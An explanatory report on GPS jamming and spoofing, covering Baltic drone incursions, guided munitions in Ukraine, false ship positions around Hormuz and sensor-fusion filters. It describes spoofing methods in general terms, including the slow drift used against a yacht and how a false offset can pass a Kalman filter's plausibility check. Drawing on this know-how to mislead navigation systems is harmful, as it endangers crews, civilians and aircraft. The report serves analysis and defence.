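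American officials confirmed that Iran had the drone but attributed the loss to a malfunction. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates primarily by an inertial system and uses GPS only secondarily. Some US officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. The analyst Dan Goure, however, thought the largely intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure. No public evidence has settled the matter.

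A test in June 2012 showed that part of the Iranian account was possible in principle. At White Sands in New Mexico, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The signals falsely indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend until a safety pilot took over. Because the helicopter relied on civil GPS, the test is weak evidence about a military drone with inertial navigation and access to encrypted signals. It also did not involve landing an aircraft at a chosen place.

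### Radar operators and fighter pilots

False GPS signals do not change where a drone appears on an air-defence radar, which measures position from the drone's echo. The track is accurate, but it does not show what the object is or who sent it. After an object crossed Lithuania from the direction of Belarus in September, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, the head of the country's crisis centre, explained that radars record a moving point with a speed, altitude and location. In Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says drone likely crossed airspace into Kaliningrad* (2026), he says the object was most likely a drone and does not rule out that it belonged to a smuggler.

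A drone flying out of Russia towards a NATO city looks like a Russian attack. On 1 September Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border, one of them heading for the city of Narva. The military activated ground-based air defences, warned the public and sent up Turkish jets (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). The drone turned back before reaching the border, but half an hour later another entered Estonia further south. The alert was the right decision given what the operators could see, whatever had put the drone on that course.

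Radar does not always track the drones. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and when wreckage turned up near Aakre on 24 August, the authorities could not tell when the drone had arrived. Conversely, Helsinki Airport stopped flights for several hours on 15 May over a reported incursion, but the Finnish armed forces later said that no drone had violated the country's airspace.

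On 19 May Estonian air surveillance tracked the drone before it crossed the border, and a control centre in Latvia directed the interception. The pilots identified the target by eye, then fired one missile. Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister at the time, gave the drone's trajectory as the reason for shooting it down, according to AP's *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026). A pilot can tell a drone from a light aircraft by eye but cannot see where its operator meant it to go. The intended destination hardly mattered for this decision, because a stray attack drone endangers people below, whoever launched it.

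Latvia's rules also require visual identification and certainty that firing will not endanger civilians. Meeting these requirements takes time and does not guarantee a hit. On 11 November, NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

The clearest case for such rules is Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which was flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024. According to Small Wars Journal, a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot it down after GPS jamming, and 38 people died. The aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, whose official inquiry published a preliminary report in February 2025. The report described a loss of GPS and damage by metal objects from outside the aircraft, but did not state where they came from. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian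 missiles had exploded near the airliner while Ukrainian drones were in the area.

Small Wars Journal cites a study published in *GPS Solutions* in March 2026 as saying that these would be the first civilian deaths "directly attributable" to GPS radio interference. The known sequence of events does not support wording that strong. A missile brought the aircraft down, and jamming an airliner's GPS does not change where it appears on a radar screen. The jamming may have contributed by making it harder to land and so keeping the airliner in defended airspace longer. But the fatal error was probably misinterpreting the radar track, which a visual check could have caught.

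### How the alliance judged intent

To decide whether they were under attack, governments needed to know who had sent the drones and why. The drones came during Ukrainian raids, which suggested that they were Ukrainian. Wreckage supported this, and the Ukrainian government admitted it. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, saw no reason to invoke Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one of them feels threatened. But after a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, on 29 May and wounded two people, Romania's foreign minister said that the strike could justify such consultations.

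Latvia still summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires over the Rēzekne incident, saying that the drones had come from Russian territory and that Russia's war put the region at risk. *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace* (Gayle and Schultz, 2026) reports that NATO played the incidents down, while countries in the region believed that Russia was trying to divide the alliance.

On 7 May Russia's Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of attacking St Petersburg through Latvian airspace, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). After the shoot-down over Estonia, Russia warned of retaliation if Ukraine launched drones from the Baltic states. Latvia rejected the accusation, and Pevkur said that Ukraine had never asked to use Estonian airspace and that Estonia had never given permission. Meduza found no independent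 confirmation of the Russian claim. But a drone that strays over Latvia and then turns back towards Russia would leave a radar track that seems to support Russia's account.

The same dispute came up in November, when Russian Telegram channels claimed that a drone had flown from Lithuania into Kaliningrad. In Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says it detected no drones after Kaliningrad claims* (2026), Vitkauskas says the accompanying pictures were not authentic and dismisses the possibility that a drone had crossed the country unnoticed. Estonia's trouble with low-flying drones suggests that radar alone does not justify that much confidence.

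Wreckage may also become less useful as evidence. In August Lithuania's defence minister warned that Russia could stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure with parts recovered from Ukrainian drones, according to Euronews' *Russia might use fake Ukrainian drones to target Baltic infrastructure, Lithuania warns* (2026). Investigators who found Ukrainian components in the wreckage could then wrongly blame Ukraine.

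## Land: guided weapons in Ukraine and the search for backups to GPS

Three years before Ukrainian drones strayed over the Baltic states, Russian interference was already making US-supplied guided shells and bombs less accurate in Ukraine. Most accounts describe jamming, so these weapons probably lost their position data more often than they received false data. But an outdated accuracy figure for a weapon can mislead a planner as badly as a false coordinate.

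### Excalibur, JDAM and other guided weapons

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers towards coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. An inertial system guides it, and GPS corrects that system in flight. The known success rates come from confidential Ukrainian military assessments, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024, which The Washington Post obtained and described in May 2024. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, more than 50 percent of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months the rate had fallen below 10 percent.

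The New York Times saw one of the Ukrainian reports. Kyiv Post, citing the Times article, says the hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. Two artillery commanders said the military had stopped using the weapons, according to The Japan Times (2024), which carried the same article.

The assessments attribute the decline to GPS jamming, but the evidence has gaps. Crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period, and nobody saw where many of them landed. Kyiv Post points out that the articles do not say how close a shell had to land to count as a hit, and that crews may have skipped steps in the lengthy programming or used target coordinates from a different map system. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and GPS jamming cannot explain this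 for the ones that do not use GPS. The reported cost of a successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, whereas a fall in the success rate from 55 to 6 percent should have raised it about ninefold. The decline was clearly steep, but its exact size is uncertain.

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Ukraine received an extended-range version that glides on wings. It surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that leaked American documents pointed to the same problem. The United States and the manufacturers delivered more resistant guidance systems in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July, but the overall rate stayed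 above 60 percent for much of the year.

Jamming alone does not easily explain the largest misses. Kyiv Post quotes US Air Force figures showing that half of all JDAMs land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. The 30-metre figure assumes an accurate starting position from the aircraft and a flight of no more than 100 seconds. A 20-metre miss is therefore normal without GPS, but a miss of 1.2 kilometres needs another cause, such as a longer glide, a poor starting position from Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft, wrong target coordinates or spoofing.

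The GBU-39, a smaller guided bomb, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time when aircraft dropped it. According to the Ukrainian assessments, this was because its small size makes it harder to detect and intercept, but that does not explain why jamming had so little effect. A version launched from the ground by rocket was ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this version, had failed for reasons including jamming, tactics and logistics.

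Jamming could push the GPS-guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers 15 metres or more off target, so Ukrainian forces sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing. Ukraine also asked for older unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area and don't use GPS. Kyiv Post reported an American plan to fit some JDAMs with seekers that home in on jammers. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map.

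No comparable success rates for 2026 are public. In *Navigating Without GPS*, a 2026 Belfer Center paper, Catherine Mignone writes that Russia has jammed and spoofed GPS across Ukraine continuously since 2022, but her evidence on Excalibur and JDAM comes from 2024 reporting. Those results are a poor guide to today's weapons because both sides adapt quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told The New York Times that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

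### What a planning model gets wrong

Planners commonly describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the shots land. If the error is random and equally likely in every direction, the chance that a shot lands within a distance R of the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose that a shell destroys a gun if it lands within 20 metres. For a CEP of 5 metres and a CEP of 50 metres, the chances are

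1 − 0.5^16 ≈ 0.99998

1 − 0.5^0.16 ≈ 0.105

A tenfold increase in CEP reduces the chance of a hit from near certainty to about one in ten. If the Ukrainian reports had counted a hit as landing within 20 metres, the fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 percent would mean the CEP had grown from about 19 metres to 67.

Firing more shells makes up for random scatter. With a CEP of 50 metres, ten shells have a 67 percent chance of at least one hit, and 28 have a 95 percent chance.

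Now suppose that the CEP is 5 metres again, but every shell steers for a point 50 metres east of the gun. A shell would have to miss that point by at least 30 metres to land within 20 metres of the gun. The chance of that is below 0.5^36, or one in 69 billion, so 28 shells do no better than one in practice. Spoofing that shifts every shell's position equally would have this effect. So would a single false target coordinate from a reconnaissance drone, even if the shells receive GPS perfectly. But a shared offset is easier to correct once somebody notices it, because the shells land in a tight group. The crew can move the aim point 50 metres west, as long as the offset stays the same.

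A planning model that stores a hit probability for each weapon will make errors if that probability is still based on a CEP of 5 metres. It will assign one shell to each gun and, unless somebody checks the results, record the gun as destroyed. After ten such missions it will count ten guns destroyed when the true number is about one, and infantry may advance towards the other nine. Its safety calculations will also be wrong, because with a CEP of 50 metres one shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres from the target, while with a CEP of 5 metres practically none do.

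The model could learn from its misses, but slowly. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the hit rate is still 55 percent rather than 6 percent. Each observed miss multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.94/0.45, or about 2.1, so the lower rate becomes more likely only after about ten misses in a row. Shells that nobody observes don't change the odds. If the model then treats the misses as random scatter, it will recommend firing more shells, which won't help if they are all offset by the same amount. To tell scatter from an offset, it needs data on where the shells landed as well as whether they hit.

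### M-code and the ground system behind it

The main American response is M-code, the encrypted military signal, which an enemy cannot counterfeit without the secret key. According to GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024), it also resists jamming because it has higher power and uses a broader range of frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the satellite signal were ten times stronger, the same jammer would have to move to about a third of its original distance from the receiver to block it.

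A close or powerful enough jammer can still block M-code, and an enemy can still rebroadcast it. Encryption would not have caught the false time data of 2016 either, because it came from real GPS satellites. GAO's *GPS Alternatives* (2022) concludes that vulnerabilities will remain even after the upgrades. RNTF's *GAO* (2024) calls M-code "only a marginal improvement" that Russia or China could easily overcome, but offers no measurements to support this.

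Few American units can use M-code yet. The Pentagon had hoped for a first operational capability in 2009. About 700 types of weapon system will eventually need M-code receivers, possibly more than a million of them. By July 2026 the Army office responsible had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel* (2026). Tests on a Navy destroyer had slipped from 2025 to fiscal 2027, and the small receiver meant for missiles and guided bombs was still in development. SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment at 2049 or later.

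The receiver card for aircraft and ships fell short of its accuracy requirement in tests on the Gray Eagle, a large Army drone. The Army judged the accuracy good enough for its own needs, and the Pentagon relaxed the requirement. But the Gray Eagle does not pass data to GPS-guided weapons, according to *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E). DOT&E wants a further test on an aircraft that passes data to such weapons, such as the B-2 bomber.

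The Gray Eagle is the only Army drone due to get M-code. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that small drones lack the space and power for it and will "require other solutions". A future Excalibur with M-code could therefore fly precisely to the wrong place if a small drone had worked out the target coordinate from false civil GPS signals.

M-code also depends on the ground system that controls the satellites. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was meant to provide M-code's full capabilities, better monitoring and stronger cyber defences. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was due to finish in 2016. The Space Force accepted the system in July 2025 but then found extensive problems when testing it with the rest of GPS. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026, after it had cost about $6.27 billion (U.S. Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning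 System Next Generation Operational Control*, 2026). An earlier projection was $3.7 billion (Breaking Defense, *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*, 2026).

Colonel Stephen Hobbs, who commands the unit that operates GPS, said that the faults "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk". That risk is a good reason not to switch, since a ground software error already caused the 2016 timing fault. The Space Force will instead keep upgrading the existing control system, which dates from 2007 and can already operate a core version of M-code.

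### Backups and how they fail

GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon was managing its alternatives to GPS less carefully than GPS itself. Of five alternative PNT programmes in development, four had incomplete business cases, without documents such as an acquisition strategy or an independent cost estimate. All four were Navy programmes. The council that oversees the department's PNT work had mostly discussed GPS modernisation at its recent meetings, and had set neither objectives nor measures of progress for the alternatives. GAO had reported in 2021 that programmes tended to require GPS-level accuracy by default, even where a mission needed less. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would put a senior official in charge of coordinating all this work, according to RNTF.

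Backups to GPS are usually built on inertial navigation, even though its position estimates drift over time. Sensors based on ultracold atoms could drift much more slowly, but Mignone expects it to take five to ten years before they are in regular use on small vehicles.

Image matching compares a camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Tomahawk cruise missiles used it from 1986, and GAO puts the modern version's accuracy at about 10 metres. Cloud can hide the ground, and snow or a change of light can stop the software from recognising a place. Shelling could do the same in a town. The method also has no landmarks to match over open sea.

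Terrain matching uses the height of the ground instead of its appearance. A radar or laser altimeter measures how the ground rises and falls along the route, and software searches a height map for the same profile. Radar works through cloud, but over a plain or a lake many places have almost the same profile.

The Earth's magnetic field also varies slightly from place to place because of the rocks below. An aircraft can measure these variations and compare them with a magnetic map to find its position to within about 100 metres, according to GAO. But the aircraft's own electronics disturb the measurements, and no detailed public map covers the whole world.

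Satellites in low orbit could provide both position and time. They are much closer to Earth than GPS satellites, so their signals can be stronger, and they can use other frequencies. But covering the globe takes many of them, and GAO expects they may be less precise than GPS. An enemy could also jam their signals or attack the satellites.

### The Belfer Center proposal

Since no single backup works everywhere, Mignone proposes a "cascade" of four methods for drones. The drone tries image matching first, then terrain matching, then the magnetic field. If confidence in one method falls below a set threshold, the software switches to the next. If all three fail, the drone continues on inertial navigation alone. Mignone wants the Pentagon to buy whole systems with documented failure modes instead of separate sensors, and to start fielding them in 2027.

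Mignone built loc8, a browser-based simulation, to illustrate the idea. It assumes an error of about 6 metres for image matching, 28 metres for terrain matching and 95 metres for magnetic field matching. In the published run, a simulated drone flew 25.26 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud cover. Image matching gave no position at any of the 44 checkpoints. Terrain matching gave one at 31 and magnetic field matching at ten, and the drone relied on inertial navigation at the other three. It therefore had a position fix at 93 percent of checkpoints, with a median error of 21 metres.

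Mignone states that loc8 is not a flight test and treats the run as a single observation. The result follows largely from the assumptions. The simulation gives terrain matching a 78 percent chance of success at each attempt and the magnetic field 88 percent. If the two fail independently, both will fail at only

0.22 × 0.12 ≈ 2.6 percent

of checkpoints, so a high fix rate was to be expected. The choice of route makes the terrain figure doubtful. Pratas is a ring of reef around a lagoon, with one low island, which is just the kind of flat surface on which Mignone says terrain matching performs poorly.

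The simulation did not test spoofing, sensor noise or deliberate attacks on the backups. Its cascade starts with GPS already lost, whereas a real drone would first have to detect that GPS was wrong. GAO describes a different Pentagon plan, which is to check sources against one another even while GPS is available. That could expose a false position, but only if the software that combines the sources does not let GPS override the rest.

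### How independent the backups are

Several backups depend on GPS in ways that are easy to overlook. A JDAM gets its starting position from the aircraft that drops it. If the aircraft is using a false position and the bomb receives no GPS after release, the bomb's inertial system keeps that error until impact. Several bombs from the same aircraft would share the error, as in the example of the 50-metre offset.

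Image, terrain and magnetic matching usually need a rough position to narrow the search of the map. If a spoofed GPS receiver supplies that position, the software may search the wrong area and find no match, or settle on a similar-looking place. Surveyors also typically use GPS to make the maps. This matters less, because spoofing today cannot alter a map made correctly years ago, but a mistake in a map would mislead every drone that carries it, just as false GPS does. Some low-orbit navigation satellites take their position and time from GPS, so a GPS fault could also affect their users.

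The backups can also fail together. Heavy cloud blocks cameras and star trackers, and neither image matching nor terrain matching works over a calm sea. In Mignone's simulation, the 2.6 percent chance of losing both terrain and magnetic fixes would rise to 12 percent if every magnetic failure happened where terrain matching had failed too.

None of the four methods in the cascade supplies the time. A drone could navigate by terrain and still put a false GPS time on everything it reports. To avoid this, it would need its own clock or another outside source of time. GAO lists atomic clocks small enough to fit on a chip, which use little power but are expensive and limited in precision. Like inertial sensors, they drift, and most forces would set them by GPS.

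## Sea: false ship positions in the Strait of Hormuz and elsewhere

Merchant ships broadcast their positions to everyone in radio range, so spoofing in one area can mislead the crews there about their own location, as well as anyone who uses the broadcasts to track traffic. By contrast, a guided shell that receives a false position misses its target but usually doesn't pass the error on.

### The Automatic Identification System

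The broadcasts are part of the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio network meant to prevent collisions. Most large ships on international voyages must use it. Each ship transmits its identity number, position, course and speed, which other ships plot on their electronic charts. Antennas on shore receive the messages from up to about 60 miles away, and satellites receive them over the open ocean. Tracking companies combine the messages to track shipping worldwide, and navies, insurers and sanctions investigators use the resulting data.

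The transmitter normally takes the position from the ship's GNSS receiver. According to Bhatti and Humphreys in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, the transmitter can switch to a backup if GNSS plainly fails. A false position does not trigger the switch, so the transmitter broadcasts the false position.

Software on the bridge uses these messages to calculate how close two ships will pass. If their true positions are p₁ and p₂, and the errors in them are e₁ and e₂, the software works with

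(p₂ + e₂) − (p₁ + e₁) = (p₂ − p₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

If both ships have the same position error, it cancels out and the collision warning is correct, although both ships may still be heading for a reef. If only one ship is inside the spoofed area, the collision calculation includes the whole error.

Radar is the main safeguard because it measures the distance and direction of other ships without GNSS. However, it does not show underwater rocks or identify the ships it detects. Some radar sets automatically match each echo with an AIS report, but this matching can fail when the reported position is false.

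A false track can also appear when every receiver is working properly. Anyone with suitable equipment can create an AIS message for a ship that is somewhere else or does not exist. Tracking companies call this "AIS spoofing", but it involves no counterfeit satellite signals and does not affect the real ship's navigation. "Fabricated message" is a clearer name because it distinguishes this practice from cases where counterfeit signals give an honest crew a false position.

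### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

False positions from ships' receivers were already common around the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Middle East on the Precipice*, by the ship-tracking software vendor Windward, counts an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June. At the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region were affected at least once in 24 hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

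The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and interference affected nearly 1,100 ships within a day. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports more than 1,650 affected ships on 7 March, which appears to be the worst day of the year. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* gives 559 for the same day. Part of the gap is probably because Lloyd's List refers to cargo-carrying ships, while Windward includes all types of vessel.

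The totals for longer periods are less reliable. Lloyd's List reports 2,694 affected vessels in the first eight days, an average of 337 a day. The average is so close to its daily figures that the total probably counts many ships more than once. A later Windward summary gives "more than 1,100" for the first two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with 1,650 on a single day.

At first the false positions mostly formed circles, like those OPSGROUP recorded in aircraft. Within a week many had become zigzags, in which a ship's position jumped from place to place. Windward found at least 30 clusters, on land and at sea, from Kuwait to Muscat. Some ships appeared at airports and at a nuclear power plant. In May, Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) described about 120 vessels in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi. Their signals gave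 a speed of nearly 50 knots, about three times what a large tanker can reach, yet their positions did not change.

Most of these reports describe jamming, but false positions in neat circles point to spoofing. Todd Humphreys, who led the drone test at White Sands, is "quite certain" that Iran is responsible, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, is less sure. He told Lloyd's List that the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Oman might also be interfering with signals to defend against Iranian drones.

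The interference eased after March but did not stop. It increased again in the Gulf in November, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which passes security warnings to merchant ships. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports up to 1,000 affected ships a day.

The number of accidents caused by navigation interference is unclear. In June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the strait. Windward reported that interference had affected Front Eagle hours earlier. The owner cited a navigational error, which could mean a false position or an ordinary misjudgement. Analysts also suspected interference when the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025.

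No publicly known investigation has traced a collision or grounding in 2026 to false positions. This is weak evidence that ships coped well, because traffic was so light that collisions were less likely anyway. UKMTO, the British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships, wrote in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that AIS showed about 90 percent fewer ships passing through the strait in August than before the war. It considered missiles and drones a greater concern than interference. Accidents may also go unrecorded, since even most attacks on ships go unreported, according to Schuler's *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (2026).

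### How crews and navies coped

Crews steered by eye and by radar, and shipping companies retrained them in traditional navigation. The British government told the maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise using alternatives to GPS (Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026)). An experienced crew could probably take a single ship through the strait by sight, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This is harder when dozens of other ships are broadcasting false positions. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, warns that crews who rely on AIS in a sudden rush of traffic may not notice a ship closing in.

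The usual system of separate lanes for each direction was suspended. Ships instead took a northern route controlled by Iran or a southern one along the coast of Oman, where the US Navy assisted them. Many switched off AIS because Iranian forces were putting particular pressure on ships that broadcast. Naval forces enforcing the American blockade in the Gulf of Oman, however, expected ships to keep AIS on unless security prevented it, and to answer questions by radio.

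Silent ships made the traffic harder to count. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists 12 crossings on 16 September, 11 of them without AIS. US Navy data for a few days the following week averaged about 30 a day, according to JMIC. On 28 July Windward had detected a jump in silent crossings only because it had timed satellite images to catch them. In November JMIC reported about 34 American-assisted crossings a day and a much smaller number from independent tracking. The two figures cover different ships, so neither is the total.

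### The yacht experiment of 2013

A crew whose chart places the ship at an airport knows that something is wrong. In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys tested a false position that a crew could believe. With the captain's agreement, they worked aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, and sent counterfeit GPS signals to its antennas.

The false position moved slowly to one side of the planned course, as if a current were pushing the yacht. The captain followed normal procedure and steered back towards the line. Each correction brought the position on the chart back towards the plan but took the yacht further off course on the other side. The displayed position stayed within 200 metres of the plan, while the yacht ended on a parallel track about 700 metres away.

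The yacht's other instruments could not settle the matter. A compass and a speed log, which measures speed through the water, allow a crew to estimate the ship's position without GPS. But the water itself moves, and crews normally work out the current by comparing this estimate with GPS:

apparent current = GPS motion − motion through the water = real current + false motion

One measurement is not enough to separate the two terms on the right. False motion that is no faster than a plausible current looks like a current.

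Bhatti and Humphreys then built a detector that makes this comparison automatically. At fixed intervals it predicts the ship's position from heading and speed, allows for ordinary currents, and raises an alarm if the GPS position differs too much from the prediction. Very frequent checks do not help, because the false position hardly moves between checks, but a ship could reach danger during a long gap between them. They therefore chose the interval that gave the lowest integrity risk against the worst attack they considered, while allowing about one false alarm a month.

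Even then, a ship that had to stay within 200 metres of its course had about a 90 percent chance of leaving the safe corridor without triggering an alarm. With a limit of 3 kilometres, the chance was 67 percent, and it fell close to zero only at about 7 kilometres. The method could therefore protect a ship in the open ocean but not one approaching a harbour.

The recordings from the yacht agreed with the theory. The detector missed the slow stage of the attack. In four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began, it caught a later, deliberately obvious stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the researchers assumed a constant speed. They doubted that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could catch a subtle attack in time. They recommended receivers that recognise counterfeit signals themselves, for example by using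 two antennas.

Comparing radar echoes from the coast with the chart would help considerably. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, so a ship in the middle there has both shores roughly within radar range. But even on a normal day, tides, coarse charts and radar errors often keep the echoes from matching the chart, and many crews do not trust the comparison.

Crews can also overlook much plainer evidence. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose on the way from Bermuda to Boston. The receiver switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers later made the loss of GPS more obvious on the bridge, but spoofing doesn't trigger those warnings because the receiver still has a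 signal.

### Warships that were not there

Someone can fabricate AIS messages that place a ship anywhere, without being near the ship. In February 2021 AIS showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in the false messages that genuine ones lacked, then searched a worldwide database for it. He found suspicious tracks for nearly 100 warships, most American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

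Bergman checked the tracks against images from two European satellites. One uses radar, which works through cloud and reliably shows ships longer than 50 metres. For 15 ships from seven navies, a satellite had taken an image while the suspicious track was being recorded, and none of these images showed the ship. When the same ships sent normal messages, the images always showed a vessel in the right place.

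One false track was for the survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen, which is 100 metres long but was missing from an image that clearly showed two trawlers of 35 and 27 metres. Another placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland. Britain's Ministry of Defence said there had been no "operational impact", but that such manipulation "could result in a serious incident" (BBC News' *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*).

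The false track of the British destroyer HMS Defender came closest to causing one. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the ship sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam showed that it had never left the dock. On 23 June, HMS Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021) conflates the two voyages, an easy mistake when a false track comes days before a similar real one.

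Bergman could not establish who had made the false tracks. Only shore stations, not satellites, had reported them, and a station in Poland had supposedly received a signal from a ship more than 300 miles away. This suggests that somebody sent at least some of the messages to tracking websites over the internet rather than by radio, in which case nearby ships would have seen nothing unusual.

A supertanker at Hormuz also seems to have been fabricated. On 22 and 23 November 2026, the Iranian ship Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared to sail out past the American blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no permanent registration number or earlier voyages, and that analysts doubted it existed.

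### How software responds to false tracks

Ship-monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as impossible speeds, long gaps in transmission, circling, meetings at sea or entry into forbidden waters. Spoofed receivers can produce all of these patterns at once. A ship that AIS wrongly places in an Iranian port looks like a sanctions breaker, and Windward warns of "false compliance alerts", though it does not say how many.

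False alerts caused by interference could quickly come to far outnumber correct ones. In an invented example, software watches 1,000 ships, ten of which are smuggling. If it flags 90 percent of smugglers and 1 percent of honest ships, it raises about 19 alerts, nine of them correct. If interference then gives 300 honest ships suspicious tracks, the software raises about 316 alerts, still with only nine correct.

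Operators could set the software to ignore impossible positions or everything in the affected area, but it would then miss any smuggler there too. A law-abiding ship can also cause two errors at once. AIS shows it where there is no ship, while a satellite image shows a ship at its true position that appears not to be transmitting, as if it were trying to hide.

Fabricated messages are more likely to go unflagged, because the forger can choose a normal speed and a sensible route. A check of the registers would catch the Khat Shekan but not the Swedish warships, whose messages carried real identity numbers. Bergman's method did better. All 15 of the flagged ships he could check were confirmed as false. If those 15 were a fair sample, up to 18 percent of the flagged ships could still have been flagged wrongly, at the 95 percent confidence level. The result also does not show how many false tracks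 the method missed, and a forger who learned the pattern could avoid it.

A false border crossing is the most dangerous case for a military user. Software that compares a ship's position with a boundary will report an intrusion whether the error comes from a receiver fault or forgery. In November 2020, a suspicious track showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Bergman thought a real intrusion was unlikely because it would probably have provoked a reaction and made the news. He could not check the track against a satellite image because the supposed visit was too short for any satellite to photograph the area in time.

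## Sensor fusion: experiments in which false GPS overrode other sensors

The yacht that Bhatti and Humphreys led off course in 2013 had little to check its GPS against. Self-driving cars and many drones carry more sensors, and their software compares the readings many times a second. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested the software of a self-driving car and found that the other sensors usually exposed a false GPS position, as people often argue in reply to warnings about spoofing. At certain moments, however, the software followed the false position and rejected the correct sensor.

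### How a Kalman filter weighs a false position

The usual method of sensor fusion is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and of how uncertain that estimate is. It repeats two steps. The prediction step moves the estimate forward by the motion that the inertial sensors have measured, and raises the uncertainty because those measurements contain errors. The correction step compares the prediction with a new position from GPS or another sensor and moves the estimate part of the way towards that position.

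A number called the gain determines how far it moves. For a vehicle on a straight line, let x be the predicted position, P the square of its uncertainty, z the new measurement and R the square of the measurement's typical error. Then

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K × (z − x)

new P = (1 − K) × P

If the prediction is much more uncertain than the measurement, the gain K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. If the measurement is much more uncertain, K is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves.

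Most such systems also check each measurement for plausibility before using it. The chi-squared test divides the squared disagreement by the amount of disagreement to expect:

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

The filter treats the measurement as an outlier if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. With a single coordinate, genuine measurements produce a result above this value 5 percent of the time by chance.

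Suppose GPS has a typical error of 1 metre (one standard deviation) and spoofing shifts the measured position by 1.5 metres. The table compares two filters whose predictions are both correct but have different uncertainties.

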